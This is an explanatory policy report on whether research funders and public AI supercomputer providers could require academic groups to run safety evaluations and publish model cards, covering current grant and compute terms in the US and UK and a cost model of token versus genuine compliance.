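# Can research funders spread AI safety practices in universities?

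## Funders, compute and the safety practices in question

A research funder is a public agency or charity that gives researchers money or computing time. The best known in the United States are the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Britain has UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public agency, and Wellcome, a charity. Researchers must meet certain conditions to receive, keep or renew this support, such as getting ethical approval before experimenting on people or putting the resulting papers where anyone can read them.

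Funders could use the same device to spread AI safety practices in universities. A funder could require anyone who builds an AI model with its money, or on its computers, to test the model for harmful behaviour before releasing it and publish an honest account of where it fails. No funder seems to have tried exactly this at scale, so there is no direct evidence of whether it works. It might change how academics build and release models, but it might also create a lot of paperwork.

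Computing time is a promising way for funders to spread safety practices, because AI research needs a lot of it and many university groups cannot buy enough. According to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which lends AI computing to American researchers, has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024. Bruch (2026) reported that in September 2026 NSF committed $35 million over five years to a centre that will run the permanent version.

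### From application to renewal

A grant begins with a proposal from a principal investigator, the academic who will lead the project and be responsible for it. At NIH, according to UC Davis Health, outside scientists score the proposal and an advisory council then reviews it again, from about the second to the eighth month after submission. Applicants with good scores then send "just-in-time" information, such as ethics approvals, which NIH does not need until an award looks likely. After a final administrative check, NIH sends the money, normally to the university.

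From then on the grant holder must submit reports. Under NSF's *Award Administration* rules, the annual report is due 90 days before the end of each budget period, and a late report delays the next instalment. If the final report is late, NSF holds up pending proposals from everyone who led the award. UMass Lowell told its researchers about a stricter scheme, with notices going out from October 2023, under which NSF could withhold cash from awards whose reports were 60 days overdue. Two of the three NSF divisions taking part in the scheme fund computing research.

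An NIH-funded project can continue through two types of application, both on the list that Texas A&M University (2025) gives its staff. A non-competing continuation releases the next year of funding from an existing award. A competing renewal requires the project to compete against other proposals again.

A compute allocation gives a researcher a fixed amount of time on a shared computer, but no money. The time is usually counted in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one hour of running one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip on which people train AI models. The whole allocation cycle can be over before NIH has finished reviewing a grant application.

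Suppose a pharmacy department wants to take a small language model that anyone can download, fine-tune it (train it further) on questions and answers about medicines, and release the result. Under the Gateway route in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* call, the group could ask for 10,000 GPU hours on one of two British machines, enough to keep eight GPUs busy for 52 days. A staff member gives the request a light review. If it succeeds, the group can expect access about a month after applying. It accepts the terms by logging in and has three months to use its hours. After using more than 90% of them, it can ask once for another 5,000.

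Funders scrutinise larger requests for computing time more closely. In the *AI open access call* (2026), a UK round for projects of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours, applicants each reviewed up to five other proposals, and one of the four criteria was how a project would handle ethical or responsible-research concerns. ACCESS, the programme that allocates time on NSF-funded computers, requires only an abstract for its smallest awards, one page for the next size up, three to five pages above that, and a full panel review for the largest. For all but the largest awards, it releases at most half the available credits at the start and the rest after the researcher submits a progress report of up to three pages.

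Funders also have leverage when researchers seek renewal. Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities, requires a research group to file a short report on its last allocation before it can get another (Harrison, *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources*). INCITE, which allocates time on the US Department of Energy's leading supercomputers, requires holders of multi-year awards to submit a renewal proposal for their second and third years.

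Outside bodies, chiefly UKRI and a government department, allocate hours on Isambard-AI, the computer operated by the Bristol centre BriCS. BriCS itself may not grant or extend hours. But under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, the university can ask users for information to verify that they are complying, and can suspend those who seem not to be. A safety condition on Isambard-AI would therefore probably need both UKRI to refuse hours and the university to cut off access.

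For the pharmacy group's model, a funder could attach a condition at any of six points:

| Point | What the funder could require | What it could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A plan for testing and documenting the model | Entry to the competition |
| Review | A plan good enough to earn marks | A higher ranking |
| Award | Agreement to test before release | Access to the machine |
| Mid-project report | First test results | The remaining hours, or next year's money |
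| Final report | Full results and finished documents | Review of the group's next proposal |
| Renewal | Evidence that the last model met the terms | A new allocation |

The group applies before its model exists, so the funder can judge only a plan. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) contrasts funders, who step in early, with AI conferences, which see a paper only after the research is complete. Researchers can still change course at the early stage, but by the time there are test results to inspect, the group has used most of its compute hours. ACCESS partly addresses this problem by holding back half the credits, although its progress reports cover the research and not the safety of what it produces.

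### Evaluations, model cards and dataset documentation

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can or does behave harmfully, or fails in ways that matter. The pharmacy group might write 300 questions about overdoses, drug interactions and doses for children, where a bad answer could hurt someone. It would put them to both the original and the fine-tuned model, and have two pharmacists mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the fine-tuned model gave many more dangerous answers, the group would have a reason to retrain it or not release it.

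A model card is a document that developers release with a model, giving its purpose, training, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the idea as a record of one or two pages. Its template has nine sections, from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. It calls for results split by group (age, sex, skin type), so that readers can see when a model with a good average performs badly for some people. The paper includes sample cards for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Misuse of general-purpose chatbots was not its main focus, so a funder concerned about that would have to add to the template.

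The pharmacy group's card might list students revising for exams as the intended users and mark use by patients choosing a dose as out of scope. The results section might report unsafe answers to 31 of the 300 test questions, mostly questions about children.

Dataset documentation records where the data came from, who labelled it, what the researchers removed and what is missing. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a companion to the model card and mention "datasheets for datasets" as one format. The group's datasheet might record that hospital pharmacists wrote the answers between 2019 and 2023, that the group deleted patients' names, and that only 2% of the questions concerned children. Anyone reading both documents could then guess why the model does badly on children's doses.

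Only the evaluation tests how the model behaves. A model card and a datasheet are records, and a group can fill in most of their sections without testing the model.

### Compliance, change and spread

Studies of funders' rules often report a single success rate, which can refer to any of three different outcomes. Compliance means that researchers met the funder's condition, as far as the funder can measure. A real change in the work means that the condition changed the model or the decision to release it. Spread means that researchers adopted the practice in projects the condition does not cover.

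The pharmacy group could meet the wording of the condition without doing the work it was meant to bring about. This is called token compliance, or box-ticking. Suppose a doctoral student downloads a ready-made set of harmful questions, none of them about medicines, a week before the final report is due and a month after the model went online. The student runs the set once, pastes the score into a model card, and writes under "limitations" that the model may sometimes be inaccurate. An officer at the funder opens the link, sees text under every heading and marks the project as compliant. Nobody retrains the model or reconsiders its release. The group trains its next model on the department's own computer and releases it without a card.

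Superficial compliance need not involve bad faith. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research council required nanoscientists to submit a register of risks with their grant applications. The form invited them to list environmental, health and societal impacts. Most wrote about fairly minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none covered future effects on society. In interviews they said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. AI documentation is similarly uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that developers concentrate on model details, training data and intended use, and are weak on limitations and evaluation procedures. One plausible reason is that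 the weaker sections take the most work to fill in, but this doesn't show that the developers were going through the motions.

A group can also change its work and still fail to comply. If the pharmacists had tested the model halfway through, found the problem with children's doses and added data to fix it, but forgotten to file the card, the funder would count them as non-compliant.

The three outcomes need different evidence. A funder that receives cards from 95 of 100 projects knows its compliance rate. To find out whether the condition changed anything, it would need to compare what the funded groups built and released with the work of others, ideally similar groups that had no such condition. Spread is harder to establish. If other laboratories begin to publish evaluations, the cause may be the funder, but it may equally be a journal's rules, a conference checklist or a change in what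 researchers consider normal.

### Paying for safety research and requiring safety practice

Funders already support AI safety in a more familiar way, by funding research on it. The first call of the NAIRR Pilot gave priority to projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including work on testing AI systems, making models interpretable and resisting deliberate attacks. Successful applicants had to submit two brief updates and a three-page final report, and to publish openly. The call did not require anyone to run a safety evaluation on a model they built. The University of Bristol's *Grant Terms* also list AI safety research among the purposes of Isambard-AI.

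Such priorities attract people who want to work on safety, or who are willing to do so to get computing time. They can also become less prominent. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) has a list of focus areas that puts interpretability, security and trust on one line with methods for scientific discovery. The other lines cover topics such as automation, sensitive data and workforce training.

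A condition on everyone reaches researchers who did not choose to work on AI safety. The pharmacy group, for example, wants a medicines model. It has no particular interest in safety, may not know how to run an evaluation, and will weigh the task against its other work. Whether funders can spread safety practices depends on how groups like this one respond. A successful safety research programme is poor evidence of that, since its participants chose the subject. The two policies do help each other, because safety researchers write the tests that a condition could require others to run. A good ready-made test for medical models would save the pharmacists weeks.

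### Why look at open science

There is no trial of a safety condition to draw on, so the closest large body of evidence comes from open science. For years funders have told grant holders to make their papers free to read, share their data and report the results of clinical trials. An AI safety condition would involve largely the same funders and universities, and funders could use largely the same penalties, such as delaying payments or renewals. The open-science rules also bind researchers regardless of their interest in openness. Funders are still adjusting these rules. In April 2026, NIH (2026) introduced a pilot format for data-sharing plans with a simplified set of required elements.

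The main difference between open-access rules and requirements for safety evaluations is how easily a funder can check compliance. A clerk or a short program can find out whether a paper is in the public archive. An evaluation can be worthless because the questions were too easy or had nothing to do with the model's likely use, or because the group tested one version and released another. To notice such problems, a funder needs someone who knows the field and has time to read closely, and perhaps some GPU hours to run the test again. Shared data falls in between, since a file can be present but unusable. If researchers often ignore open-access rules, which are easy to check, a funder should expect worse compliance with evaluation requirements. If they mostly obey those rules, the funder can reasonably expect to receive model cards, but it will have learned little about the quality of the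 testing behind them.

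## What grant notices and compute terms ask today

American agencies announce each grant competition in a notice of funding opportunity, which sets out the programme's goals, how reviewers will score applications and what winners may not do with the money. Operators of public supercomputers publish access terms. Agencies and operators usually ask for legal compliance, open results and some attention to ethics. A requirement to test a model for harmful behaviour is much harder to find.

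### AI conditions in American grant notices

Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO*, searched American grant notices for conditions on AI. Their sample was 40,514 complete notices from 2009 to 2024, taken from Grants.gov, the federal clearing house, and excluding defence and intelligence agencies. Of these, 633 contained at least one of 13 terms from the government's definitions of AI, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model". They read these notices and discarded the ones where the term was incidental, for instance in a boilerplate appendix, which left 407.

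Most of the 407 promote AI in some way. The largest group, 124 notices, offered money for research on AI, while 108 paid for education and training and 60 for building a tool. Another 109 suggested AI as a means to some other goal, as when a housing programme proposed machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction. Only nine notices, about 2% of the 407, set a condition or a review criterion specific to AI. Examples include:

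| Agency | What the notice required or ruled out |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy, 2024 | Applicants had to describe their AI methods and the staff responsible for them |
| Department of Health and Human Services, 2024 | Applicants had to show familiarity with federal principles for safe and responsible AI |
| National Institute of Justice, 2018 | Winners had to hand over prototypes of anti-trafficking tools for outside auditing |
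| Library of Congress | Winners could not produce teaching materials with generative AI, though spellchecking was fine |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2024 | A water pollution programme would not fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning |
| State Department | Human rights programmes could not focus on AI without a clear strategic use for it |

Most of these rules cover whether grant holders may use AI or must disclose that they used it. The anti-trafficking grant comes closest to requiring a safety evaluation, because it called for an audit of the tool by someone other than the developer. But the audit came at the end of the award, when the agency had little money left to withhold. An applicant could probably satisfy the health department's criterion with a well-informed paragraph.

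Another State Department notice, for a programme on Eastern Europe, excluded AI projects, partly because the department had no expert who could assess them.

Bateyko and Levy also describe what can happen when a grant notice leaves out a rule. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had paid for security cameras to reduce crime in public housing. In 2023 journalists reported that some housing officials were using the cameras to watch tenants, in some cases with facial recognition, and to collect evidence for evictions. Members of Congress asked the department to intervene, but the officials had broken no rule. The department then banned automated surveillance in future grants. Agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun, so a funder that waits until something goes wrong before requiring model testing can usually apply the requirement only to the next round of applicants.

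The data behind the count of nine don't include NSF or NIH, which is a serious gap for universities. Those two are probably missing because they run their own clearing houses. Other agencies could choose whether to upload the full text of a notice. Bateyko and Levy also left out general rules, such as data-management policies, unless the agency had linked them to AI. Their study is good evidence that AI conditions were rare across much of the government, but weaker evidence about university science.

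### Why federal AI risk rules left out grants

The White House could have made such conditions common, but seems to have deliberately chosen not to. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets government-wide rules for federal spending, implemented it through a memo called M-24-10. The memo required agencies to manage the risks of the AI they used themselves but expressly exempted grants, even though advocacy groups had urged OMB to include them during the public consultation. Agencies could still apply the practices to their grants voluntarily, but Bateyko and Levy found little sign that they did. Of 22 agency plans for complying with the memo, only two mentioned grants or financial assistance, both briefly.

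The same executive order led to a biosecurity policy that did attach risk controls to grant funding, so the administration had no general objection to using grants this way.

President Trump rescinded the order in early 2025, and OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, which also leaves out grants. When an agency buys an AI system for a "high-impact" use, which can include some medical uses, M-25-21 calls for an impact assessment, testing before deployment, continued monitoring and consultation with the people affected. It calls for none of this when the agency pays a university to build the same system. Bateyko and Levy found 25 notices in settings that resembled the high-impact ones, including policing, education and healthcare, though a notice doesn't give enough detail to tell whether a particular project would count as high-impact.

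They also mention one later exception, a January 2025 call from the National Institute of Justice for proposals to evaluate AI in criminal justice. It required applicants to identify the risks to safety and rights from the AI in their own studies, using wording borrowed from M-24-10. An agency can evidently write such a condition without waiting for OMB.

### The grant rules proposed in 2026

OMB has proposed rewriting the Uniform Guidance, the general rulebook for federal grants. OMB and 41 other agencies and departments published the proposal on 29 May, according to a Congressional Research Service (CRS) briefing, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) gives the aims as transparency, accountability and oversight. Neither the CRS briefing nor a longer analysis by EducationCounsel, an education law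 and policy organisation, lists an AI-specific condition among the main changes (*Overview & FAQs of OMB’s Proposed Regulations on Federal Financial Assistance*, 2026). But some of the changes would affect how a funder could use a safety condition.

One provision of the draft would let an agency add conditions to any award that carries "elevated programmatic risk". The draft ties this risk to how a programme is run and how well the agency can monitor the money. A medical model that recommends dangerous doses doesn't obviously fit, but the draft doesn't define the phrase, so an agency might interpret it broadly enough to cover such a model.

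Harvard EELP's *OMB Proposed Rule to Ensure Federal Financial Awards Align with Administration Priorities* (2026) reports that award recipients would also have to commit to following the administration's policies and guidance on "Gold Standard Science", a set of principles from a 2025 executive order. These include reproducibility, openness about error and uncertainty, and acceptance of negative results. An honest model card would serve all three, so an agency could plausibly ask for one on that basis. However, EducationCounsel warns that it is unclear how agencies would apply the standard.

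The proposal would also make it easier to take money away. An agency could end a discretionary award if it decided that doing so was in its own interest, or suspend one for up to 90 days. These powers could give a safety condition more force, but they might encourage testing less than they seem to, because a research group that tests its model carefully could still lose its grant when the government's priorities change. Senior political appointees would also check proposals against the president's priorities and could not routinely defer to peer reviewers, so a safety condition would depend heavily on who was in office.

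None of this is in force. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that a temporary spending law, signed on 2 September, stops OMB from finishing the rule until 11 December. Unless Congress extends the block, OMB can finish the rule after that date.

Some agencies had begun to follow OMB's proposed grants rule before it was final. NSF was one of them but has since backed away, according to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026). Others are still writing parts of the proposal into their own policies, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule.

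### The terms for Britain's AI supercomputers

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government's outline of the scheme, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, requires every project to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. It also describes a route that gives small and medium-sized firms up to 20,000 GPU hours to develop AI products before launch.

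Reviewers assess ethics more formally in the competition for larger awards. In the 2026 *AI open access call*, which offered about 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, they assessed applications against four criteria: fit with the government's priorities, ambition, the need for more computing power to progress, and "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations, including how to manage these considerations".

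Under this wording, the pharmacy group could answer with a plan to test its model for dangerous advice about doses. It could also write about patient confidentiality, energy use or approval from the university's ethics committee, without mentioning the model's behaviour.

Even a good answer on ethics may make little difference to who gets the hours. After review, UKRI sorts applications into three tiers. The top tier has priority, with a partial lottery if necessary, and middle-tier applications may then receive hours by partial lottery until the budget runs out. A strong ethics section therefore helps most when it moves an application up a tier. The call doesn't weight the criteria differently or set a minimum mark for ethics alone.

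Successful applicants must also accept the machine's access terms. The University of Bristol requires users of Isambard-AI to obey the EU's AI Act where relevant, along with any British law on AI, and to follow government guidance when they run AI systems. These clauses add little to existing law. The AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so it will often require nothing of an academic project, although a group that releases its model to the public may lose the exemption.

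Users must also share the useful results of their research with the public, and may not use the machine commercially. The duty to share could conflict with a safety condition. Suppose the pharmacists' tests showed that their model was too dangerous to release. They could publish a paper about the failure and keep the model private, which would arguably satisfy the terms. But the terms do not cover this case, so a funder that added a safety condition would be wise to state that researchers may withhold a model on safety grounds.

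The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, which contains the grant terms for the machine, acknowledges that AI supercomputers raise ethical and legal challenges and requires any necessary ethical approval before work begins. However, it defines "the Project" as installing and running the machine, and expressly excludes users' research on it. It also allows the funder to demand a "safety risk assessment", but this appears under health and safety, alongside the duty to provide safe working conditions for staff.

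None of these British documents requires a model card or a safety evaluation. UKRI sends each successful applicant an offer letter with the terms of the award, and could add a requirement there for particular projects.

The university could also change the access terms without negotiating with every user, as long as it acts in good faith and considers the change reasonable. It must give notice of material changes, and anyone who continues to use Isambard-AI accepts the new terms. The legal obstacles to adding a safety condition therefore look small.

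The six priority areas of the 2026 call were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. Safety research was not among them, although it is one of Isambard-AI's stated purposes.

### The American and European schemes

The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) included less ethics oversight than its planners had proposed. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended that the operator work with an ethics advisory board to vet proposed research for its effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and that users take regular training on these subjects. The vetting would have resembled Stanford's ethics review, which researchers had to complete before the university released certain internal grants. It would have fallen short of a safety evaluation, since a panel can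 approve a proposal without anyone testing the resulting model, but researchers would have had to think about harm before they got any computing time.

The pilot's first call, in 2024, instead favoured safety only as a research topic.

The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the new operations centre for the permanent version with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF's announcement mentions no safety evaluations, model cards or ethics reviews. But the centre will run the national portal and train users, so it could introduce a common requirement and teach people how to meet it. This is complicated because both federal facilities and private companies supply the resources. The pilot had more than 25 private partners, and a common requirement would probably need their cooperation.

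EuroHPC, the body through which the European Union and participating countries buy and share supercomputers, handles ethics mainly through applicants' declarations. Reviewers judge large applications on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. Applicants separately complete an ethics self-assessment covering matters such as personal data and research on people. This kind of form can alert the operator to a problem, but an applicant gets no extra marks for an excellent testing plan. The British call allows reviewers to reward such a plan. A funder could combine the two approaches by requiring a short declaration from everyone and scoring the testing plans of projects where the model could do real harm.

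### How much academics depend on public computers

A condition on computing time has force only if researchers would struggle to get the time elsewhere. Two studies for the British government give some idea of how many would. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) cites a finding by the consultancy London Economics that 43 universities ran 414 projects in the scheme's early phase. Most of the users the consultancy surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. They might tolerate one more requirement, although the survey didn't reach people whom the application process had put off.

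The other study, by the consultancy Technopolis, estimated that national facilities supply just under a third of the computing that academics use. The true share may well be lower. Technopolis warned that its survey probably overrepresented users of the national facilities because of how it invited responses. The University of Birmingham's *Your chance to shape funding into national AI and HPC infrastructure* reproduces one invitation, which addressed readers as "active users" of high-performance computing for AI. Someone who trains small models on a departmental workstation might well have ignored it.

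Even if the estimate is right, a national condition would not cover about two-thirds of academic computing. Almost half of the users in the survey, who included people in industry, worked on local or private clusters. The pharmacy group's model is small enough that the group could probably move to such a cluster if the national terms became a nuisance. A group training a much larger model would have fewer alternatives, so the condition would most affect the biggest academic projects. This may suit a funder worried about powerful general-purpose models, but it is less useful if the main concern is small models in sensitive fields such as medicine.

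The funder's leverage also changes with supply, because researchers who fear losing scarce computing hours have more reason to comply. The machines could meet demand in the period that London Economics studied, but they already showed signs of strain as the government opened them to more users, especially start-ups. Britain plans to expand the scheme to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030. This could bring many more projects under its terms, but it could also make each allocation easier to replace.

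The users are changing too. Technopolis found that research that refers to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% over five years. Some researchers in these fields will know little about testing models, so a condition that covered them would need to come with training or ready-made tests.

### How reviewers use the criteria

The published criteria don't show how reviewers apply them. Bateyko and Levy give the example of a 2018 American grant for mapping the inside of buildings with lasers. The notice required applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely, but its scoring section awarded points for understanding the programme's goals and didn't mention laser safety. Applicants had to guess whether a careful safety plan would earn them points, because a reviewer could have treated it as essential or ignored it without contradicting the notice.

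The British call leaves similar room for judgement. Applicants review each other's proposals and lose their own place in the competition if they miss the review deadline. A fusion researcher might have to assess the pharmacy group's ethics section. One reviewer could give that section high marks for a paragraph on patient confidentiality, while another could mark it down for not mentioning overdoses.

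UKRI could measure the criterion's influence by comparing reviewers' marks and comments on ethics with the final tiers. If applications with weak ethics sections reached the top tier as often as others of similar scientific quality, the criterion would have little effect on who gets the hours. To find out whether it affects the research, UKRI would also have to check whether successful applicants carried out the plans they had described.

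## When a condition changes the work and when it yields only paperwork

A researcher who wins computing time with a good testing plan must still decide whether to carry out the plan. Testing takes time, and a superficial report may satisfy the funder as well as a thorough one. A simple model of this decision shows which features of a funder's condition matter most. Sociologists of organisations explain the same behaviour differently, and some of their explanations contradict the model.

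### A researcher's three options

Suppose a funder requires a safety evaluation and a model card. The researcher can ignore the requirement, hand in a token answer or do the work. Each option has an expected cost, measured here in hours of the researcher's time:

- Doing nothing costs pL, where p is the chance that the funder notices the missing documents and L is the loss if it does.
- A token answer costs t + qL, where t is the time it takes to fill in the form and q is the chance that the funder recognises the answer as empty.
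- Real work costs r − b, where r is the time a proper evaluation takes and b is whatever the researcher gains from it, such as a better model.

The researcher picks the least burdensome option. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI safety evaluations. Suppose a proper evaluation takes 60 hours and brings the researcher no benefit, so r = 60 and b = 0. A token answer takes 3 hours. A researcher who is caught loses 400 hours, or ten weeks' work, which might be how long the pharmacy group would take to replace its lost computing time. The funder notices 90% of missing documents.

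Leaving the form blank then means losing 360 hours, so nobody does it. Real work takes 60 hours, and a token answer takes an average of 3 + 400q hours, where q is the share of token answers the funder catches. Real work takes less time only if q is above 57/400, or 14.25%. If the funder catches just 5% of token answers, a token answer takes an average of 23 hours, well below the 60 for real work.

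Now suppose someone gives the group a ready-made test for medical models. The evaluation takes 25 hours instead of 60, and its results save the group 5 hours of later repairs. The net time for real work drops to 20 hours and the threshold to 17/400, or 4.25%. A funder that catches 5% of token answers would then get real evaluations.

| Situation | Doing nothing | Token answer | Real work | Cheapest |
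|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, q = 5% | 360 | 23 | 60 | Token answer |
| No tools, q = 20% | 360 | 83 | 60 | Real work |
| With tools, q = 5% | 360 | 23 | 20 | Real work |
| With tools, q = 5%, loss halved to 200 | 180 | 13 | 20 | Token answer |

In general, real work beats a token answer when q is greater than (r − b − t)/L, so groups with different skills will respond differently to the same condition. A machine-learning group that could do the evaluation in 15 hours has a threshold of 3%. At q = 5%, it would test properly while the pharmacists, without tools, would only fill in the form, and both would count as compliant.

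### What the funder can change

The threshold does not depend on p, the chance of catching a missing document. If p were 5%, doing nothing would lose a researcher 20 hours on average, and many researchers would send no documents. Raising p to 90% would bring in the documents, but they would be token answers unless q also rose. Under this model, therefore, when a funder starts to penalise missing paperwork, the number of documents should jump while the amount of real testing barely changes.

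Raising q is harder, because it takes readers who know the field. If an expert reader spots half of all token answers, the funder must have experts read 28.5% of reports to reach the 14.25% threshold. With the ready-made test, 8.5% would be enough.

The penalty for token work must also be serious. Many funders would be reluctant to take computing time from a group that had submitted something, and might just ask it to try again. A group that was caught would then only have to spend the 60 hours that a proper evaluation would have taken anyway. Groups would therefore do better to submit token work first unless the funder caught at least 95% of such submissions.

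Mistaken penalties, by contrast, raise the threshold. Suppose an official reads the pharmacists' honest report of 31 unsafe answers and concludes that they failed the condition. If this happened to 3% of honest reports, doing the real work would mean an expected loss of another 12 hours, and the threshold would rise to 17.25%. A funder can reduce this risk by stating that an honestly reported bad result meets the condition.

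AI tools could make a condition more or less effective. A language model can draft a plausible card in minutes, but this hardly changes the threshold, since t was only three hours. A drafted card detailed enough to fool a reader would matter more, because it would lower q. AI agents that write and run the tests would reduce r, which favours real work.

### Formal rules and everyday work

The model treats q as something the funder can set. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives reasons to think that funders will keep it low. The paper examines the gap between an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and procedures) and what its staff do day to day. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations adopt formal structure because outsiders expect it, rather than to coordinate complicated work, which was the usual explanation. A safety department, for example,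 makes a company look responsible, which helps it win support and defend itself against charges of negligence, whether or not the department makes anyone safer.

Following official rules closely can get in the way of the work, because general rules don't fit every case. A government curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a particular classroom. Rules from different authorities can also conflict. Organisations cope by keeping the formal structure in place while staff do the work as they see fit, which sociologists call decoupling. Managers then avoid inspecting closely, since that would expose the gap between the rules and the work, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

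Meyer and Rowan add that outside bodies, including government agencies and accreditors, often cooperate by taking credentials and vague goals at face value. They also observed that American state governments often insisted on evaluating special programmes in welfare and education but usually did not evaluate those they funded routinely. Similarly, officials might read every report on an AI safety condition in the pilot year but only count the reports by the fifth.

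This account predicts that model cards will become common and look much alike, while the testing behind them varies widely. This gap between paperwork and practice, called decoupling, should also be worse where outsiders find results hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car, but proving that a school has taught its graduates badly is much harder, and Meyer and Rowan place research units closer to schools than to carmakers. If funders kept up serious inspection for years and the quality of evaluations rose with it, that would be evidence against Meyer and Rowan's account.

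The article makes a theoretical argument, illustrates it with examples, and proposes studies to test its claims. It does not treat decoupling as fraud. Staff who keep up appearances may work hard in private to make things turn out well. The pharmacists might test their model carefully in ways the template has no room for, then fill in the template with whatever fits, and an assessor who read only the card would underestimate their testing.

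Token compliance can also arise without anyone choosing it. For *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned.

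Universities are at least as loosely organised as multinationals, so the same thing could easily happen there. A doctoral student who runs a ready-made set of questions may believe that this is what the funder wants. A bigger penalty would frighten this student, who still wouldn't know how to do better. British nanoscientists who filled in a risk register similarly felt they lacked guidance. A funder could find out which problem it has by giving some groups a worked example of a good evaluation. If their evaluations improved even though the work took just as long, confusion was probably part of the problem.

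### Real tests that miss their purpose

In the three-choice model, real work counts as success. But an organisation can carry out a policy faithfully and still not achieve the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends. They consider it more common and more consequential than the older gap between policy and practice, which should matter less as organisations face growing pressure to do what their policies promise.

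The pharmacy group could fully comply with the funder's condition without making the model safer. It could spend the full 60 hours, have two pharmacists mark every answer and report the results honestly. But if all 300 questions were single, well-phrased queries, the test might miss the mistakes the model makes when a worried parent asks a muddled question and then two more.

Bromley and Powell expect organisations that monitor work whose link to its goal is unclear to develop more complicated internal structures, reform constantly, and divert resources from the main goal. For a safety condition, this would mean new compliance staff and repeated revisions of the template, with little change in how often the released models give dangerous answers. A funder could test the prediction by comparing models from groups that evaluated properly with models from similar groups that did not. A clear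 difference in the models' behaviour would be evidence against the prediction.

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that reducing one gap can widen the other. His examples are voluntary standards such as Fairtrade, whose organisers cannot easily see what distant farms do or what effect it has. They try to prevent token adoption with precise rules that apply to everyone, strong incentives and training in standard methods. These measures make cheating harder, but they fit badly because farms and their problems differ. Wijen quotes critics of Fairtrade who reported farmers' fears that enforcing the ban on child labour could cut family incomes and so make it harder for children to attend school.

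A funder that wanted a high q could require every group to run the same 500 harmful questions and upload the log. A program could check the log in seconds, so token answers would almost disappear. But a set written for general-purpose chatbots might contain nothing about children's doses, and running it would leave the pharmacists less time for the questions that mattered. If each group designed its own test, the tests would suit the models better, but empty work would be harder to spot.

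Wijen thinks the conflict can be reduced but not removed. One of his remedies is to develop "niche institutions" for particular settings. In AI, this could mean one shared test for medical models and another for models that help design proteins. Specialists in each field would still have to write the tests and keep them up to date.

His argument is conceptual, and the research he cites on whether sustainability standards work is inconclusive. Some studies found benefits, others found modest effects, and some found no effect or a negative relationship.

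Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, argue that the two gaps are different problems. In their view, when an organisation adopts a policy only for show, the issue is whether outsiders will keep accepting it as legitimate, whereas a sincere effort that fails is a technical problem. Much of their argument is about the foundations of sociological theory, but the distinction also matters in practice. Closer inspection may deter a group from faking an evaluation, but an honest group will not learn from it which questions to ask.

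They also argue that Wijen's account is too static, because empty promises can change behaviour over time. Critics can hold a company to a standard it has publicly committed to, and the company may end up doing what it had only claimed to do. The pharmacy group might write in its first card, without much thought, that it will test children's doses in the next version. If a hospital later asks for the results, the group will find it awkward to have none.

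If Haack and Schoeneborn are right, cards that are thin in the first year should improve by the third or fourth, especially where outsiders read them and ask questions. Meyer and Rowan's account gives less reason to expect improvement. A study of only the first year could not distinguish between the two accounts.

### What auditing does to the work

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in a 1997 book on the "audit society" that organisations reshape their work to make it easy to audit. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021), he traces this process to the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an outsider check what someone did. People who produce these records day after day become inclined to keep producing them, which helps auditing persist and grow.

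A pharmacist who wants to know whether a model is dangerous might spend an afternoon talking to it and following up anything odd. This can find problems nobody had thought of, but the record is messier than the scored results from a list of 300 fixed questions. If compliance with a funder's condition is audited, the research group therefore has a reason to prefer the list, and students trained there may come to think that testing means working through one.

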